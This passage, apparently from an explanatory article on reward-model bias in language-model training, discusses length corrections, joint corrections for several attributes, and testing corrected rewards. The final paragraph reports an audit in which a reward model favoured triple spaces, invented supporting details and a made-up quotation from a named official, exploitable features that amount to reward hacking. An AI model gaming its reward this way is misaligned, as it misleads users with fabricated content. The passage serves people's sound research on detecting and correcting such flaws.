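Leaving a known bias in place also has drawbacks, and these results give no reason to do so. In the illustration, an uncorrected reward lengthens answers by 1 + r, while a corrected one lengthens them by only r. A small rise in confidence may be acceptable if answers are much shorter as a result. The classification accounts for this trade-off only if the measure of true quality does.

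A developer can also subtract only part of the length term. When subtracting all of it lowers quality, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several fractions. If some fraction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length probably carried information the developer wants to keep.

Another option is to correct for several attributes at once. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) proposes such a method, on the grounds that earlier corrections mostly handle one kind of bias or only linear correlations. In the illustration, removing both length and confidence from the reward would mean that training no longer pushes the model to change either. But a joint correction still has to estimate each attribute's contribution from some set of responses, and it may remove useful information that the attributes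 share.

Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to test each corrected reward by training briefly against it, or by using it to pick the best of many responses, with at least two different starting models. They also advise reporting quality along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. These tests can only rule out substitution among the attributes measured. Another group audited the Skywork reward model from the length-penalty experiment and found that it gave higher scores to triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A language model judge rated these features poorly, but a developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed them.
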